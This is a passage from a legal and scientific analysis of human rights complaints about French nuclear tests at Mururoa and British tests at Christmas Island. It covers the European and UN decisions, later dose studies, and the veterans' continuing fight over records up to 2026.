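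They also feared that the new explosions would break up an atoll that earlier tests had weakened. The Commission answered that scientists disagreed about this, and that nothing suggested these tests would cause such a disaster. It declined to judge the scientific reports the two sides had submitted.

The former Mururoa workers could complain about past tests as well as future ones, and France admitted that the atmospheric tests had caused some contamination. But three of the workers gave no proof of having worked there, and three others gave no dates. The Commission said that none of the applicants had produced any document about their health, such as a hospital report, a diagnosis of the cause of an illness or a decision on a disability claim. Some alleged that the authorities had refused them access to their medical files, but they had no evidence of this. Those who complained about their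 property had not documented their ownership or estimated their losses.

The remaining applicants lived more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site and had never worked there. Their only argument was that migrating fish might carry contamination to them. The Commission thought this too remote and too poorly supported, and rejected the whole application as manifestly ill-founded.

### Could a better case have succeeded?

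Andreas Kley-Struller, a Swiss lawyer who commented on the decision in 1997, thought the applicants had made it easy for the Commission to reject their complaint. He considered it largely political and supported by general reports and magazine articles. The only medical report in the file, from a clinic in Bonn, concerned a former Mururoa worker who had suffered from fever, tiredness and breathlessness, but the clinic wrote it shortly after the complaint and gave no complete diagnosis. Kley-Struller wanted treatment records going back years. He believed that nuclear tests at Mururoa could in principle violate the right to life, and he did not think the decision had weakened the Convention as a protection against environmental harm.

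He was right about the former workers. People who worked at a test site can usually say when they were there, and can usually produce a doctor's letter if they have been ill. With better records, the Commission would at least have had to explain whether past exposure was enough.

But better records might not have changed the result even for them, because the application challenged only the decision of June 1995. An old illness might show that atmospheric tests had injured someone, but not that new underground tests would injure him again. A complaint about the old tests would have been a different case, with its own problems of proving causation.

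For everyone else, probably no pleading could have met the legal test in 1995, because hardly any of the information was public. *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* (Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed, 2021) reports that France published its first official estimates of the doses from the atmospheric tests in 1997, two years after the decision, and did not declassify the underlying measurements until 2013. In October 1995 the chairman of the European Parliament's environment committee, after hearing speakers from both sides, complained of a "tremendous dearth" of reliable information on public health, according to *Data disclosure only fuels nuclear debate*. Even the Brussels Commission had difficulty getting information, since France carried out the first test before sending the relevant documents, according to CORDIS's *Commission publishes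 draft report on French nuclear tests*.

The Commission required convincing evidence from the applicants before it would use its own powers to establish the facts. This matters most for the argument about precautions. To show that France had been careless, the applicants needed to know how it had drilled and sealed the shafts and what its instruments had recorded, and France held almost all of that information. The Commission could have admitted the case and then investigated. It would be unreasonable to admit every complaint on suspicion alone, but a more workable rule would require less proof from applicants when the State controls the evidence and has kept inspectors away from part of it.

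### Bordes and Temeharo: the evidence on each side

France objected to the Geneva complaint on the ground that Strasbourg had already dealt with the matter. Its reservation to the Optional Protocol barred the Committee from considering a matter that another international body had already considered. Tauira and Bordes had originally been parties to both complaints, but on consecutive days in August 1995, Bordes withdrew from the Strasbourg case and Tauira from the Geneva one. Since no complainant was left in both, the Committee held that it did not need to decide whether the reservation applied.

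France then gave the Committee a detailed defence of its tests:

- It had designed its drilling and sealing techniques to contain the radioactivity, and it denied that earlier tests had cracked the atoll.
- Radioactivity at Mururoa was the same as on other Pacific islands. In 1994 the level of caesium-137, a long-lived product of nuclear fission, was a third of that in mainland France, where fallout from the Chernobyl accident was still measurable.
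- The ocean would dilute anything that reached the lagoons to harmless levels.
- It had let in several outside missions, including one led by the oceanographer Jacques Cousteau in 1987, and laboratories in California and Monaco had praised its monitoring.

The complainants' lawyer replied that no independent international body had investigated the new tests, and that France had not mentioned the warnings about leaks in the reports it cited. She pointed to findings of iodine-131 and caesium-134 in the Mururoa lagoon as signs that the shafts were leaking. She also blamed the tests for ciguatera, a fish poisoning caused by a toxin from algae that grow on dead coral. A report by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had criticised the lack of medical supervision of the islanders.

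The iodine was potentially her best evidence. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so if it was in the lagoon, it had come from a recent explosion. France's comparison of caesium levels in 1994 did not rebut this, because it described conditions before the new tests began. But the lawyer apparently had no measurements showing that iodine from the lagoon of a closed military atoll had reached the two people in Papeete, some 1,200 kilometres away.

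She conceded that it was too early to measure the contamination of the food chain, because cancers can take 10 to 30 years to develop. She argued that the Committee should assess the size of the risk when it considered the merits, and that a plausible case was enough for admissibility. France argued that Article 6 applies only to a threat that is real, immediate and to some degree certain.

### Paragraphs 5.4 to 5.9

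In paragraph 5.4 the UN Human Rights Committee said a victim must show that the State has already adversely affected her enjoyment of a right, or that there is a "real threat" that it will. It cited the Woensdrecht decision as authority, but in that decision it had required the effect to be imminent.

The new wording could have helped people exposed to radiation, because a threat can be real without being imminent. Someone who swallows plutonium today faces a real threat of cancer, though the cancer may be decades away. But in paragraph 5.5 the Committee asked whether the tests had violated the complainants' rights or presented an "imminent threat" to them, then returned to "real threat" at the end of the paragraph.

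The key sentence of paragraph 5.5 is also garbled. The Committee wrote that the complainants had not substantiated their claim that the tests "did not place them in a position" to call themselves victims. Read literally, this means they had failed to prove that they were not victims. The French text, the UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication No 645/1995* (1996), lacks the second "not", and the Committee plainly meant that they had not shown that they were victims. The French text also ends the paragraph with an "imminent" violation where the English has a "real threat". The English is the original, but the mismatch suggests that the Committee used the two expressions interchangeably and did not mean to relax its test.

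The Committee also left open whether the exposure or the resulting illness has to be imminent. In August 1995 the first explosion was weeks away, any exposure might have followed within days, and any cancer would have taken years. If the illness must be imminent, nobody can complain about low doses of radiation in advance. If imminent exposure is enough, the complaint was not premature, and the only question was whether the tests would expose anyone. The Committee decided the case after the last test and rejected it because the complainants had not substantiated it, which fits the second reading better. Someone who could prove that a planned test would contaminate her island might therefore have succeeded, although the Committee never said so.

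In paragraph 5.6, the Committee addressed the possible collapse of the atoll, which the complainants feared would cause "an accident of catastrophic proportions". It said that the claim was highly controversial even among scientists, and that it could not determine whether the claim was correct. The Commission had given almost the same answer seven months earlier.

Both bodies had reason to be cautious. The Committee appoints no geologists and cannot survey an atoll itself. If it accepted one side's experts merely because they were alarmed, any complainant who found a worried scientist could qualify as a victim. But when the complainant carries the burden of proof, leaving a scientific dispute undecided helps the state. Suppose half of the competent geologists think that a series of explosions has a one-in-a-hundred chance of breaking up the atoll, and the other half think that it has none.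 A reasonable person would treat the danger as about one in two hundred and would want to know what could be done about it, whereas a tribunal that dismisses the claim because the experts disagree is in effect treating the danger as zero.

In the Port Hope case the Committee could send E.H.P. back to the Canadian courts, but in France the Conseil d'État had held that no judge could review the decision to test. So only the State that had ordered the explosions, and the bodies it chose to admit, would examine the geology beforehand. *The Use of Scientific Experts in Environmental Cases* criticises the European Court for similar weaknesses in later environmental cases and urges it to make more use of its power to consult independent experts.

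In August 1995, three members of a UN human rights sub-commission drew a very different conclusion from the uncertainty. In *Nuclear tests and the enjoyment of human rights*, Bengoa, Koufa and Hatano (1995) proposed a resolution that called the tests a violation of the islanders' rights and said their consequences "can be neither measured nor evaluated". Because they were drafting a political text, they did not have to identify a victim.

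The Committee found that the complainants were not victims and that it need not consider France's other objections. In paragraph 5.9, it then repeated General Comment 14's condemnation of nuclear weapons, including their testing. This did not affect the outcome, but it showed that the Committee saw no contradiction in condemning nuclear tests in general while refusing to hear the people who lived in the territory where France was carrying them out.

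### What scientists found about the atmospheric tests

Later research has mostly examined the atmospheric tests, which the 1995 complaints did not directly challenge. Philippe and his colleagues used documents declassified in 2013 and a computer model of how the fallout spread to estimate that official studies may have understated the highest doses from key tests by a factor of 2 to 10. They calculated that about 110,000 people, or 90 per cent of the population at the time, could have received more than 1 mSv in a year, compared with about 11,000 in the official figures. Most of the difference comes from one test, Centaure, whose cloud reached Tahiti in July 1974.

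The estimated doses changed much less than the number of people above 1 mSv. France's atomic energy commission had estimated in 2006 that Centaure gave adults near Papeete 0.5 mSv and small children 1.2 mSv. With so many people close to the threshold, a modest correction could move most of them above it. French compensation law uses the same 1 mSv figure, so the correction matters a great deal to claimants, even though the added risk to each of them is very small.

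A third reconstruction of the Centaure fallout gave similar results by a different method. *Evaluation de l'exposition radiologique des populations tahitiennes aux retombées atmosphériques* (2025), by the French nuclear safety authority ASNR, put first-year doses between 0.4 mSv for adults and adolescents in one district and 5.6 mSv for children aged one or two in another. Doses to the thyroid gland, which concentrates iodine, ran from 3 to 59 mSv. ASNR warned that only the orders of magnitude are reliable and that nobody can use its averages to calculate one person's dose. With this study, a complainant in 1995 could have shown that the fallout reached her district, but not what dose she received.

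ASNR's predecessor began this work after Inserm, the French national medical research institute, recommended in 2021 that scientists try to refine the dose estimates. Inserm's experts had found no sign that the fallout had a major effect on Polynesians' health, but could not rule out smaller effects that existing studies had missed.

Thyroid cancer is the disease most likely to reveal a health effect from the tests. De Vathaire, Zidane and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, compared 395 patients with 555 people without the disease, matched for sex and approximate age. They reconstructed each person's dose from the declassified measurements and from interviews about diet. The patients had received an average of 4.7 milligrays to the thyroid (a milligray is a unit of absorbed dose before any weighting),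 and the others 4.6. The researchers found no clear association between dose and cancer.

That result does not exclude a real effect, because at the average childhood dose of just under 3 milligrays, the study's margin of error runs from a reduced risk to one almost 50 per cent higher. The researchers therefore also used a standard risk model based on other irradiated populations, and estimated that the tests account for 2.3 per cent of the exposed population's lifetime risk of thyroid cancer.

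Thyroid cancer is unusually common in French Polynesia, but *OverView of infectious and non-infectious diseases in French Polynesia in 2025* reports that studies have found it to be even more common in New Caledonia, where France conducted no nuclear tests. This weakens the case for blaming the tests, as many people do. Some evidence of this kind was available at the time of the complaints. *Cancer mortality in French Polynesia between 1984 and 1992*, published in 1996, examined 14 deaths from thyroid cancer. All 14 people had been living more than 1,000 kilometres from Mururoa, and all were at least 20 when the tests began, although radioactive iodine mainly endangers children. France could have used these figures in its defence if the Committee had admitted the complaint.

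### The underground tests and the atoll today

The main study of the underground tests is the International Atomic Energy Agency's investigation of both atolls, requested by France and published in 1998. It concluded that the radioactive material left there would cause no health effects that doctors could diagnose in an individual or epidemiologists could detect in a population, then or in the future, and that no further monitoring was needed to protect people's health. The later evidence therefore mostly supports France on the danger that Bordes and Temeharo complained about. It does not show that they should have been able to prove their case in 1995, since even the international experts needed access to the atolls and about two years.

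France has continued to monitor the area anyway. According to the Commission d'information auprès des anciens sites d'expérimentations nucléaires du Pacifique (2022), France's radiation protection institute has regularly measured radioactivity on seven Polynesian islands since 1998, and in 2021 and 2022 it added two more islands and six atolls in the eastern Tuamotus. On Mururoa, the military authorities run instruments that track movement in the north-eastern flank, where underground explosions weakened the rock. The catastrophic collapse the complainants feared has not happened in the thirty years since the last test, but France still considers a landslide there possible and funds a warning system.

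## British tests at Christmas Island: L.C.B. and McGinley and Egan v. United Kingdom (1998)

The people who complained about Dutch and French nuclear policy lost because they could not show that they had been harmed or were about to be, but the British applicants had already been ill. L.C.B., whose father had attended nuclear tests at Christmas Island in the Pacific, had survived leukaemia as a child. Kenneth McGinley and Edward Egan had attended the tests themselves and wanted records that might explain their illnesses. The European Court decided both cases on 9 June 1998, and all three applicants lost on the merits. Nobody had measured the radiation dose that L.C.B.'s father, McGinley or Egan received, and much of the argument was about who should bear the consequences of not knowing it.

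### Why only 1966 to 1970 counted

The facts of the first case come from the European Court of Human Rights' *L.C.B. v. The United Kingdom* (1998). L.C.B.'s father, a catering assistant in the Royal Air Force (RAF), was on Christmas Island for four nuclear tests in 1957 and 1958 and helped with the clean-up. During the tests, servicemen lined up in the open, facing away from the explosion, with their eyes closed and covered until twenty seconds after the blast. L.C.B. alleged that the purpose was to expose them to radiation as an experiment. The Government said the purpose was to protect them from eye damage and flying debris, and that they stood too far away to receive a harmful dose.

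L.C.B. was born in 1966, and doctors diagnosed her leukaemia in about 1970. Her hospital notes listed "Father – Radiation exposure" among the possible causes. She had chemotherapy until she was ten and missed half of her primary schooling. In December 1992 she learned that a veterans' association had reported many cancers among the children of Christmas Island veterans. She complained to Strasbourg four months later.

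By the time her case reached the Court, she was making two complaints about the right to life: that the State had failed to monitor her father's dose, and that it had failed to warn her parents or monitor her own health.

The Court had no jurisdiction over the complaint about her father's dose. She had not raised it before the Commission, whose decision on admissibility fixed the scope of the case. It also concerned events in 1958, but the United Kingdom had accepted individual complaints only about events after 13 January 1966. The Court could therefore judge only what the authorities did between that date and her diagnosis in October 1970.

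This cut-off removed what was probably the strongest part of her case. In 1956 the Medical Research Council had warned that radiation doses too small to matter to the person exposed might have genetic consequences. It recommended a personal dose record for everyone exposed to additional radiation at work. Two years later the armed forces kept no such record for her father. The Court never decided whether that omission breached the right to life, so the judgment does not establish that a State may leave people near a nuclear test unmonitored.

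### The duty to take "appropriate steps"

In paragraph 36 the Court said that the State has a positive duty under Article 2 to take "appropriate steps to safeguard the lives of those within its ...". Since nobody suggested that Britain had meant to kill L.C.B., the Court asked whether the State had done everything that could have been required of it to prevent her life from being "avoidably put at risk". Later applicants, including the Italian residents who won the 2025 pollution case, have benefited much more from this paragraph than she did.

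The Court then considered whether her father had received a dangerous dose. The two sides disagreed about the height of the Grapple Y explosion on 28 April 1958. An engineer who had studied photographs for L.C.B. put it at 1,000 to 1,250 metres, low enough to suck up debris from the surface, irradiate it and perhaps scatter it over 50 to 100 miles. The Government put it at 2,500 metres. At that height, the fallout would have risen into the upper atmosphere and spread around the world over several months.

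The Court accepted in paragraph 37 that nobody could be certain whether he had been harmed, because there was no measurement of his dose. But it had no evidence that he had ever reported symptoms of exposure, and radiation measurements from the time indicated that levels were not dangerous where ordinary servicemen were stationed on the island. The Court considered it more important that, given these records, officials in 1966 to 1970 could reasonably have been confident that he was unharmed.

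The absence of symptoms is weak evidence, since a man could have received several hundred millisieverts without noticing anything. The officials' confidence is a stronger argument, because Article 2 does not make a State liable for every danger that later comes to light. But that argument depends on the officials having had good records, and whether they did is now disputed.

In paragraph 38, the Court also considered whether officials should have contacted the father's family if they had had reason to fear that he had been exposed. It held that the State had to act on its own initiative only if it had "appeared likely at that time" that his exposure might have created a real risk to his daughter's health.

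This test does not seem to require that the child would probably fall ill. Suppose scientists in 1966 had good grounds for believing that one in fifty children of irradiated fathers would develop leukaemia. Any particular child would probably have stayed healthy, but the risk would have been real, and under this test the State should have warned the parents. L.C.B.'s difficulty was that the Court did not think scientists had good grounds for believing in any such risk, even in 1998.

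### The evidence about fathers and leukaemia

The best evidence for a link came from Seascale, a town beside the Sellafield nuclear plant in northern England. An official inquiry set up in 1983 confirmed that childhood leukaemia was unusually common in the area but could not determine why. In February 1990, Martin Gardner, an epidemiologist who had served on the inquiry, reported a statistical association between leukaemia in Seascale children and relatively high radiation doses that their fathers had received at the plant before conceiving them.

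Two people who had developed leukaemia and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, another blood cancer, then sued British Nuclear Fuels. The High Court in London heard *Reay and Hope v. British Nuclear Fuels* over ninety days in 1992 and 1993. More than thirty experts testified, and the parties submitted about a hundred written reports. Most of the evidence concerned whether Gardner's association was causal.

Mr Justice French called the Gardner report a good study, but he accepted some technical criticisms and thought other researchers should confirm its findings before anyone relied on them. He gave particular weight to studies of children whose parents had survived the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which showed no significant increase in either disease. He also heard a rival theory that the mixing of people in an isolated place with a very mobile population, such as Seascale, spreads an infection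 that can lead to childhood leukaemia. He found this theory, combined with chance, no less plausible than Gardner's, and the plaintiffs lost.

L.C.B. argued that the studies of survivors' children were unreliable, because researchers gathered the data from a hostile population in the chaos after the bombings and covered only 1947 to 1951. The Government replied with a study of 30,000 survivors' children born between 1946 and 1982, which also found no significant increase in leukaemia. That largely answers her point about the short period. She also cited a survey in which one in five of 1,454 test veterans had children with illnesses or defects that could be genetic. By itself this is weak evidence of harm from radiation, since many ordinary families would also report such conditions.

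In paragraph 39 the European Court found that she had not established a causal link. It added that in *Reay and Hope* the scales had tilted decisively in favour of a finding that no link existed. This slightly overstates the English judgment, in which French said that the scales tilted in favour of the defendants and that the plaintiffs had not satisfied him on the balance of probabilities. A judge can reject a claim on that basis while thinking it has a 30 per cent chance of being true.

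The difference matters because a duty to warn people about a risk should not depend on proof that the risk probably caused someone's illness. If officials in 1966 had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that irradiated fathers passed on leukaemia, they would have had good reason to tell the families. But the evidence at the time was much weaker. The Medical Research Council had warned about genetic effects in general but not about childhood leukaemia, and Gardner's report was more than twenty years away. The Court was probably right that officials could not have been expected to act on the evidence they had.

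Later research has not supported L.C.B.'s theory. Irradiating male mice can harm their offspring, but nobody has demonstrated a similar effect in people. In a 2021 study in *Science*, Yeager and colleagues examined the genomes of 130 children whose parents had been exposed to radiation from the Chernobyl accident, many of them as clean-up workers. Children of parents with higher doses had no more new mutations than children of parents with lower doses.

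A project at Brunel University also looked for genetic damage in the British veterans and their families. *UK Nuclear Test Veterans* (Anderson, 2026) describes it as the first to collect and analyse their blood. The project found no evidence of increased genetic damage in the veterans' children, according to Chatham House's *The long 'fight for justice' of Britain's nuclear test veterans* (2025), although many veterans still report disorders in their descendants and blame radiation. Neither study counted leukaemia cases, and both could have missed a small effect. But if fathers' exposure had caused a large part of the excess at Seascale, one would expect some sign of it among the children of people who had received much higher doses.

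### A warning that might not have helped

L.C.B. also had to show that a warning would have made a difference. Her expert, the American cancer statistician Irwin Bross, said that by the early 1960s doctors could produce long remissions in childhood leukaemia. He said that if they had monitored her from birth, they might have started treatment before the disease threatened her life. Osborn Eden, a professor of children's cancer in Manchester, replied for the Government that Bross was describing lymphatic leukaemia. Eden said L.C.B. appeared to have had the myeloid form, for which he could find no truly effective treatment in the 1960s. Both experts accepted that it was too late to be sure which type she had had.

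The Court concluded in paragraph 40 that the benefit of earlier diagnosis was "clearly uncertain". It added, more favourably to future applicants, that a duty to inform was "perhaps arguable". If there had been reason to believe that the applicant was in danger of a life-threatening disease because of her father's service, the State might have had to tell her parents, even if it did not think the information would help her. The Court did not need to decide this.

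That question matters a good deal to people exposed to a slow hazard. If a State has to disclose a danger only when doctors can do something about it, it can keep quiet about incurable diseases, and the people exposed cannot choose whether to seek a second opinion, have more children or prepare. A duty to disclose regardless of medical benefit would let them make those choices. But it could also frighten many people about harms that almost none of them will suffer, which is a reason to limit the duty to serious and reasonably well-supported dangers.

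All nine judges agreed that there had been no violation of Article 2.

### McGinley and Egan: a right to ask for records

McGinley and Egan could not complain about how Britain had run the tests either, because the tests took place before 1966. They complained about secrecy instead. They relied mainly on Article 6 of the European Convention, which guarantees a fair hearing, and Article 8, which protects private and family life. (Article 6 of the Covenant, on the right to life, is a different provision.)

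According to the European Court of Human Rights' *McGinley and Egan v. The United Kingdom* (1998), McGinley was an army engineer who was about 25 miles from five explosions. He said he developed blisters, nausea and diarrhoea four days after the first. In 1984 he asked for a larger war pension because of infertility, arthritis and skin problems. Egan was a stoker on a navy ship. He said the ship was 15 to 20 miles from one explosion, while the Ministry of Defence first said 70 miles and later 60. In 1965 doctors diagnosed him with sarcoidosis, a chronic disease that mostly affected his lungs.

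Under the pension rules, a veteran who claimed many years after leaving the forces needed only reliable evidence that raised a reasonable doubt about whether service had caused the illness. But the ministry told the pensions department that McGinley's exposure from the tests had been "ZERO". No one had measured his exposure. The ministry had inferred it from its view that there was no fallout where he served. When a dermatologist recommended consulting a radiation expert about McGinley's skin, the department declined because the ministry had already said that there was no exposure. Pension tribunals rejected Egan's appeal in 1972 and McGinley's in 1988.

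Film badges, which darken when radiation strikes them, would have helped settle the matter. The forces issued them to only about 1,000 people on the island, mostly civilians, who worked in controlled areas. The Government said everyone had worn a badge at earlier tests in Australia, and the badges had shown no measurable exposure for men with duties like the applicants'. The applicants said the authorities had limited the badges to avoid liability.

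The Court accepted that uncertainty about hidden damage to their health had caused the men real distress. It held in paragraph 101 that when a government engages in hazardous activities that may have hidden effects on the health of those involved, Article 8 requires an "effective and accessible procedure" through which they can seek all relevant information. This requirement was new, and in one respect it is easier to use than the right to life, because an applicant need only show that he took part in something hazardous and has reason to wonder whether it harmed his health. He does not have to prove that he was irradiated or that radiation made him ill.

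The two men nevertheless lost, by five votes to four, because the Court thought such a procedure existed. Rule 6 of the pension tribunal's rules let an appellant ask the tribunal's president to order a government department to disclose documents. Neither McGinley nor Egan had used it or explained why not. They also lost on Article 6, by six votes to three.

E.H.P. had lost the Port Hope case for a similar reason, as she had not tried the Canadian courts. The objection is fair in principle, since nobody can know that a request will fail without making it. But the Court was generous to the Government about whether Rule 6 would have worked. Ministers could block disclosure on security grounds. The Commission, which had found a violation of Article 8 by 23 votes to three, thought they probably would have. The Government then attached some of the radiation records to its written case before the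 Court and said it had never had a security reason to withhold them. The Court accepted this assurance as an indication of what would have happened at the time of McGinley's appeal, about ten years earlier.

### The four dissenters

Judge Pekkanen agreed that Rule 6 gave the men a fair pension hearing. But only people appealing about a pension could use the rule, and only for six weeks after they received the department's case. In his view, a veteran has an interest in knowing what happened to his body whether or not he wants a pension, and Britain offered no procedure for finding out apart from a pension appeal.

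Judges De Meyer, Valticos and Morenilla went further. They thought the State should have examined the men before and after the tests, followed their health while they remained in service and told them the results "without having to ask". The medical files the Government produced had long gaps around the tests. In their view, the authorities had been "grossly negligent" if they had never gathered the information, and had done something worse if they had hidden or destroyed it.

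These three judges pointed to the minutes of a meeting on 15 July 1958, at which two senior air force officers opposed blood tests for personnel at the site. One said that if a man with a clean bill of health later developed leukaemia, it might be difficult to refute the claim that radiation had caused it. The minutes show that at least one officer saw a medical record as a legal liability, but they do not prove that the authorities thought the men were in danger.

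Pekkanen's argument largely prevailed seven years later. Thomas Roche, a former soldier, had taken part in tests of mustard gas and nerve gas in the early 1960s at Porton Down, the British centre for research on chemical and biological weapons. He later suffered from high blood pressure and breathing problems, and from the late 1980s he tried to find out what he had been exposed to. He asked through his doctor, his member of parliament and the pension system, and received the records piecemeal over many years.

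In *Roche v. United Kingdom* (2005), the Court's Grand Chamber of 17 judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8. It held that someone who has persistently asked for such information should not have to litigate to get it, so Rule 6 was not enough for Roche. The judges did not overrule the 1998 decision, because McGinley and Egan had looked for records only in connection with their pensions. But a nuclear veteran who wrote to the ministry for years without success would now have a good claim. He would win a finding about access to information, but not a finding that the tests had endangered his life.

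### What the archives have yielded since

In 1998 the Court called the idea that Britain still held other relevant records no more than speculation. It has since become clear that the State held many. Government lawyers compiled a database of the test programme, called Merlin, during litigation between 2009 and 2012. Hill and Hogg (2026) say in *What secret report reveals about British nuclear weapons tests* that it contains over 28,000 files, some of which indicate fallout in the island's sediment and rainwater and raised radioactivity in its clams. By April 2026 more than 19,300 of its records were open to the public, according to *Veterans* (Sandher-Jones, 2026), the veterans minister's answer to Parliament. Few of these can be the personal dose records that McGinley wanted, since the forces never measured most men's doses.

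The ministry also asked historians in each of the armed services to look for missing blood and urine tests. For the RAF, the Air Historical Branch's *The Nuclear Test Veteran Record Discovery Exercise* concludes that most men at the 1958 tests never had a blood count. Medical officers thought the men were not at risk, and the RAF's senior doctors were sceptical of blood counts anyway. After a discussion in July 1958, apparently the meeting the dissenting judges cited, an official reported that the RAF's doctors thought blood counts "scientifically worthless" under service conditions and "immoral" to carry out.

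This complicates the accusation that the forces avoided blood tests to protect themselves from claims. Other documents show that officials wanted the tests for legal reasons, to prove they had screened out men who were already ill. The RAF doctors also had a scientific point. Radiation kills white blood cells, so a blood count can reveal a large dose, but it usually looks normal after less than a few hundred millisieverts. Normal results would therefore not have ruled out the smaller doses that can still cause cancer.

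The historians looked for the medical records of a sample of 316 men and found them for 65. Of those records, 34 contained a blood count. Every member of one unit that flew aircraft through the radioactive clouds should have had a count, but the historians found medical records for only 19 of the 97 they looked for, and counts in 13. Until 1958 no order required medical officers to put the results in a man's medical file. The ministry also destroyed six of the sampled men's files by mistake in 2023. The three team members had other duties and about two months with the medical records, so more may turn up.

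Veterans find these explanations hard to believe. The campaign group LABRATS (2026) says that 92 per cent of the Navy medical files in the review's sample lack blood tests that the rules required, and attributes this to either negligence or an intentional cover-up. Wilson (2026), in *Ministry of Defence withheld information about nuclear test veterans' records, ex-minister claims*, reports that Tobias Ellwood, a former veterans minister, has accused the ministry of deliberately withholding medical records and told the BBC that some of what it had briefed him to tell Parliament was "a complete lie". The ministry replied that it had carried out an extensive search and published the findings in full. That search may have been incomplete. Boniface (2026), in *Nuclear test veterans' medical records were gathered by secret government lab*, reports that a warehouse holds up to 50,000 paper files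 collected by Porton Down that nobody has yet examined. It is not known how many concern the nuclear tests.

### The 2014 review of the fallout data

The most important document for the 1998 cases is a 2014 review of the Clare report, a 1993 summary of the radiation measurements at Christmas Island. According to Hill and Hogg, the official position that no fallout had occurred over populated areas rested on the Clare report. Two government scientists at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains British nuclear warheads, compared the report with the original data and called it "incomplete and, in some cases, factually inaccurate". The establishment did not release their review until February 2026.

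The employees had found readings of up to seven times the natural background after explosions, and contamination in fish. LABRATS's *The Smokescreen at Christmas Island* adds that the Clare report left out a reading of three times the background level, recorded at a camp for naval personnel on the evening of the Grapple X test in November 1957. In a Commons debate (Hansard, 2026), the MP Rebecca Long Bailey pointed out that men ate the local fish, sometimes daily, and drank desalinated seawater.

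Radiation at seven times the background level may amount to a very small dose. If the natural background was 2 mSv a year and radiation stayed at seven times that level for a week, a man on the island would have received about a quarter of a millisievert more than usual, a small fraction of the dose from an abdominal CT scan. This estimate leaves out any radioactive material he swallowed or breathed in, which is the more serious worry and which the instruments did not measure.

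The readings may not have come from the bomb either. LABRATS describes in some detail the objections of Ken Johnston, a former chief scientist of the establishment who reviewed the draft in 2015, though it rejects his conclusions. Johnston noted that the November readings halved every 10 to 20 minutes. A few hours after an explosion, the radioactivity of fallout takes hours to halve, so the faster decay is a good reason to look for another source. He suggested that poorly trained operators had been handling portable sources, such as watches with radium dials, near the instruments. LABRATS says that no independent scientist has reviewed any of this, and even Johnston agreed that someone should produce a new report.

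The review casts some doubt on one of the two grounds for the L.C.B. judgment. The Court had said that measurements from the time would have given officials in the late 1960s reason for confidence. The records the Government supplied in McGinley and Egan's case, as far as the judgment lists them, all concerned the 1958 explosions. L.C.B.'s father was also on the island for a 1957 test, probably Grapple X. If the Court saw the same selection in her case, it did not see the readings now in dispute, although the State had held them all along. LABRATS also says, in *Openness & Transparency*, that the establishment told the Strasbourg court in 1997 that there had been no fallout on the island.

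But the Court's second ground was that nobody had established a link between a father's exposure and leukaemia in his child, and the new documents do not affect that ground. L.C.B. would probably lose again today. The review matters more to veterans who want pensions for their own illnesses, because they need only raise a reasonable doubt. Hill and Hogg think the readings would be more than enough to do so, but concede that a causal link with particular illnesses would be hard to prove.

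The Government has not accepted that the old decisions were wrong. Sandher-Jones called the review an "unfinished draft" and said she learned of it in December 2025, according to *Radioactive Materials* (2026), a written answer by Lord Coaker, a defence minister. She has also said government lawyers and parts of the ministry knew of it in 2014, according to Forces News' *MPs are now calling for an independent public inquiry*. When a peer asked whether the review cast doubt on evidence in earlier cases, Coaker did not answer directly, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Government reviewing fallout report after nuclear test concerns*.

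### The veterans' position at the end of 2026

In November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set up an independent panel under Bishop James Jones, who had led a similar inquiry into the deaths of 97 football supporters at Hillsborough stadium. In *PM statement on Nuclear Test Veterans* (2026), Burnham promised to agree the panel's members by the end of the year and its terms of reference by January. An interim report is due by October 2027, according to the Straits Times' *UK government launches probe into decades-long nuclear tests* (2026).

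The veterans have not got everything they asked for. Long Bailey had called for an inquiry with the power to compel evidence, a review of past court and pension decisions, and a compensation scheme. The veterans' lawyers wanted a special tribunal. The panel is a non-statutory inquiry, so it will have no legal power of its own to compel evidence. The Prime Minister's Office's *Nuclear test veterans and their families have waited too long for the truth* (2026) says that a bill now before Parliament will place a duty of candour on officials who deal with the panel, and that the Government should behave as if that duty already applied.

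Burnham also told Parliament as fact that the veterans had suffered cancers and other illnesses far above the expected rate, and that these had passed down the generations. The evidence does not support such a firm statement. In studies published from 1988 onwards, the National Radiological Protection Board, a government body, compared more than 20,000 test participants with similar servicemen who had not attended, and found broadly similar rates of death and cancer, with some signs of extra leukaemia. The Brunel research found no inherited genetic damage. The panel will have to consider these findings as well as the missing records, and its conclusions may disappoint some families.

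### Can a State benefit from not having measured?

Britain benefited in these cases from the lack of individual dose records. L.C.B. could not show that her father had received a dangerous dose, because the State had not given him a radiation badge. The ministry told the pensions department that McGinley's exposure was zero, and no record existed to contradict it. The duty the Court announced in *McGinley and Egan*, to provide a procedure for obtaining records, does not help someone about whom the State recorded nothing.

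A missing record should not always count as proof of exposure. Some 20,000 servicemen took part in the tests, many of them a long way from any fallout, and such a rule would make the State liable to men who had received no extra radiation. The decision not to issue badges may also have been honest. If earlier badges had shown nothing, issuing thousands more would have seemed a waste of effort. The lack of records has helped the State, but it may also have hurt it. If most of the men's doses were as low as the Government maintains, badges would have proved it and probably prevented much of a dispute that has now lasted more than forty years.

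A more reasonable approach is to ask why the record is missing. In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), the European Court held that the State should explain a death in custody, because only the authorities know what happened. Similar reasoning could apply to a test site that the State controlled completely. If officials had good grounds to measure someone's dose and chose not to, they should have to show that it was low. The comparison is imperfect, because injuries on a body show that something happened, whereas a veteran with arthritis may not have been exposed to radiation. But this approach would have prevented the ministry from answering "ZERO" without producing its evidence.

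A pension tribunal in 2016 dealt with the gap in another way. The ministry's expert, Richard Hallard, assumed that fallout had reached the highest levels permitted at the time and calculated the men's doses from that. The tribunal was satisfied that these "deliberately exaggerated" estimates covered every uncertainty, and the veterans lost. LABRATS regards this as a trick to get round incomplete records. In principle, though, the method is fair to people whose doses nobody measured, because it gives them the benefit of every doubt about exposure. But it depends on the upper limit, which the ministry's own expert chose. Assuming that fallout never exceeded the permitted level is generous if the monitoring was sound, but much less so if instruments were missing or readings were incomplete.

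Neither approach would have been enough for L.C.B. to win. Even if every doubt about her father's dose had been resolved in her favour, she would still have had to show that the dose endangered a child he had not yet conceived.

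## Compensation laws and damages suits for test radiation

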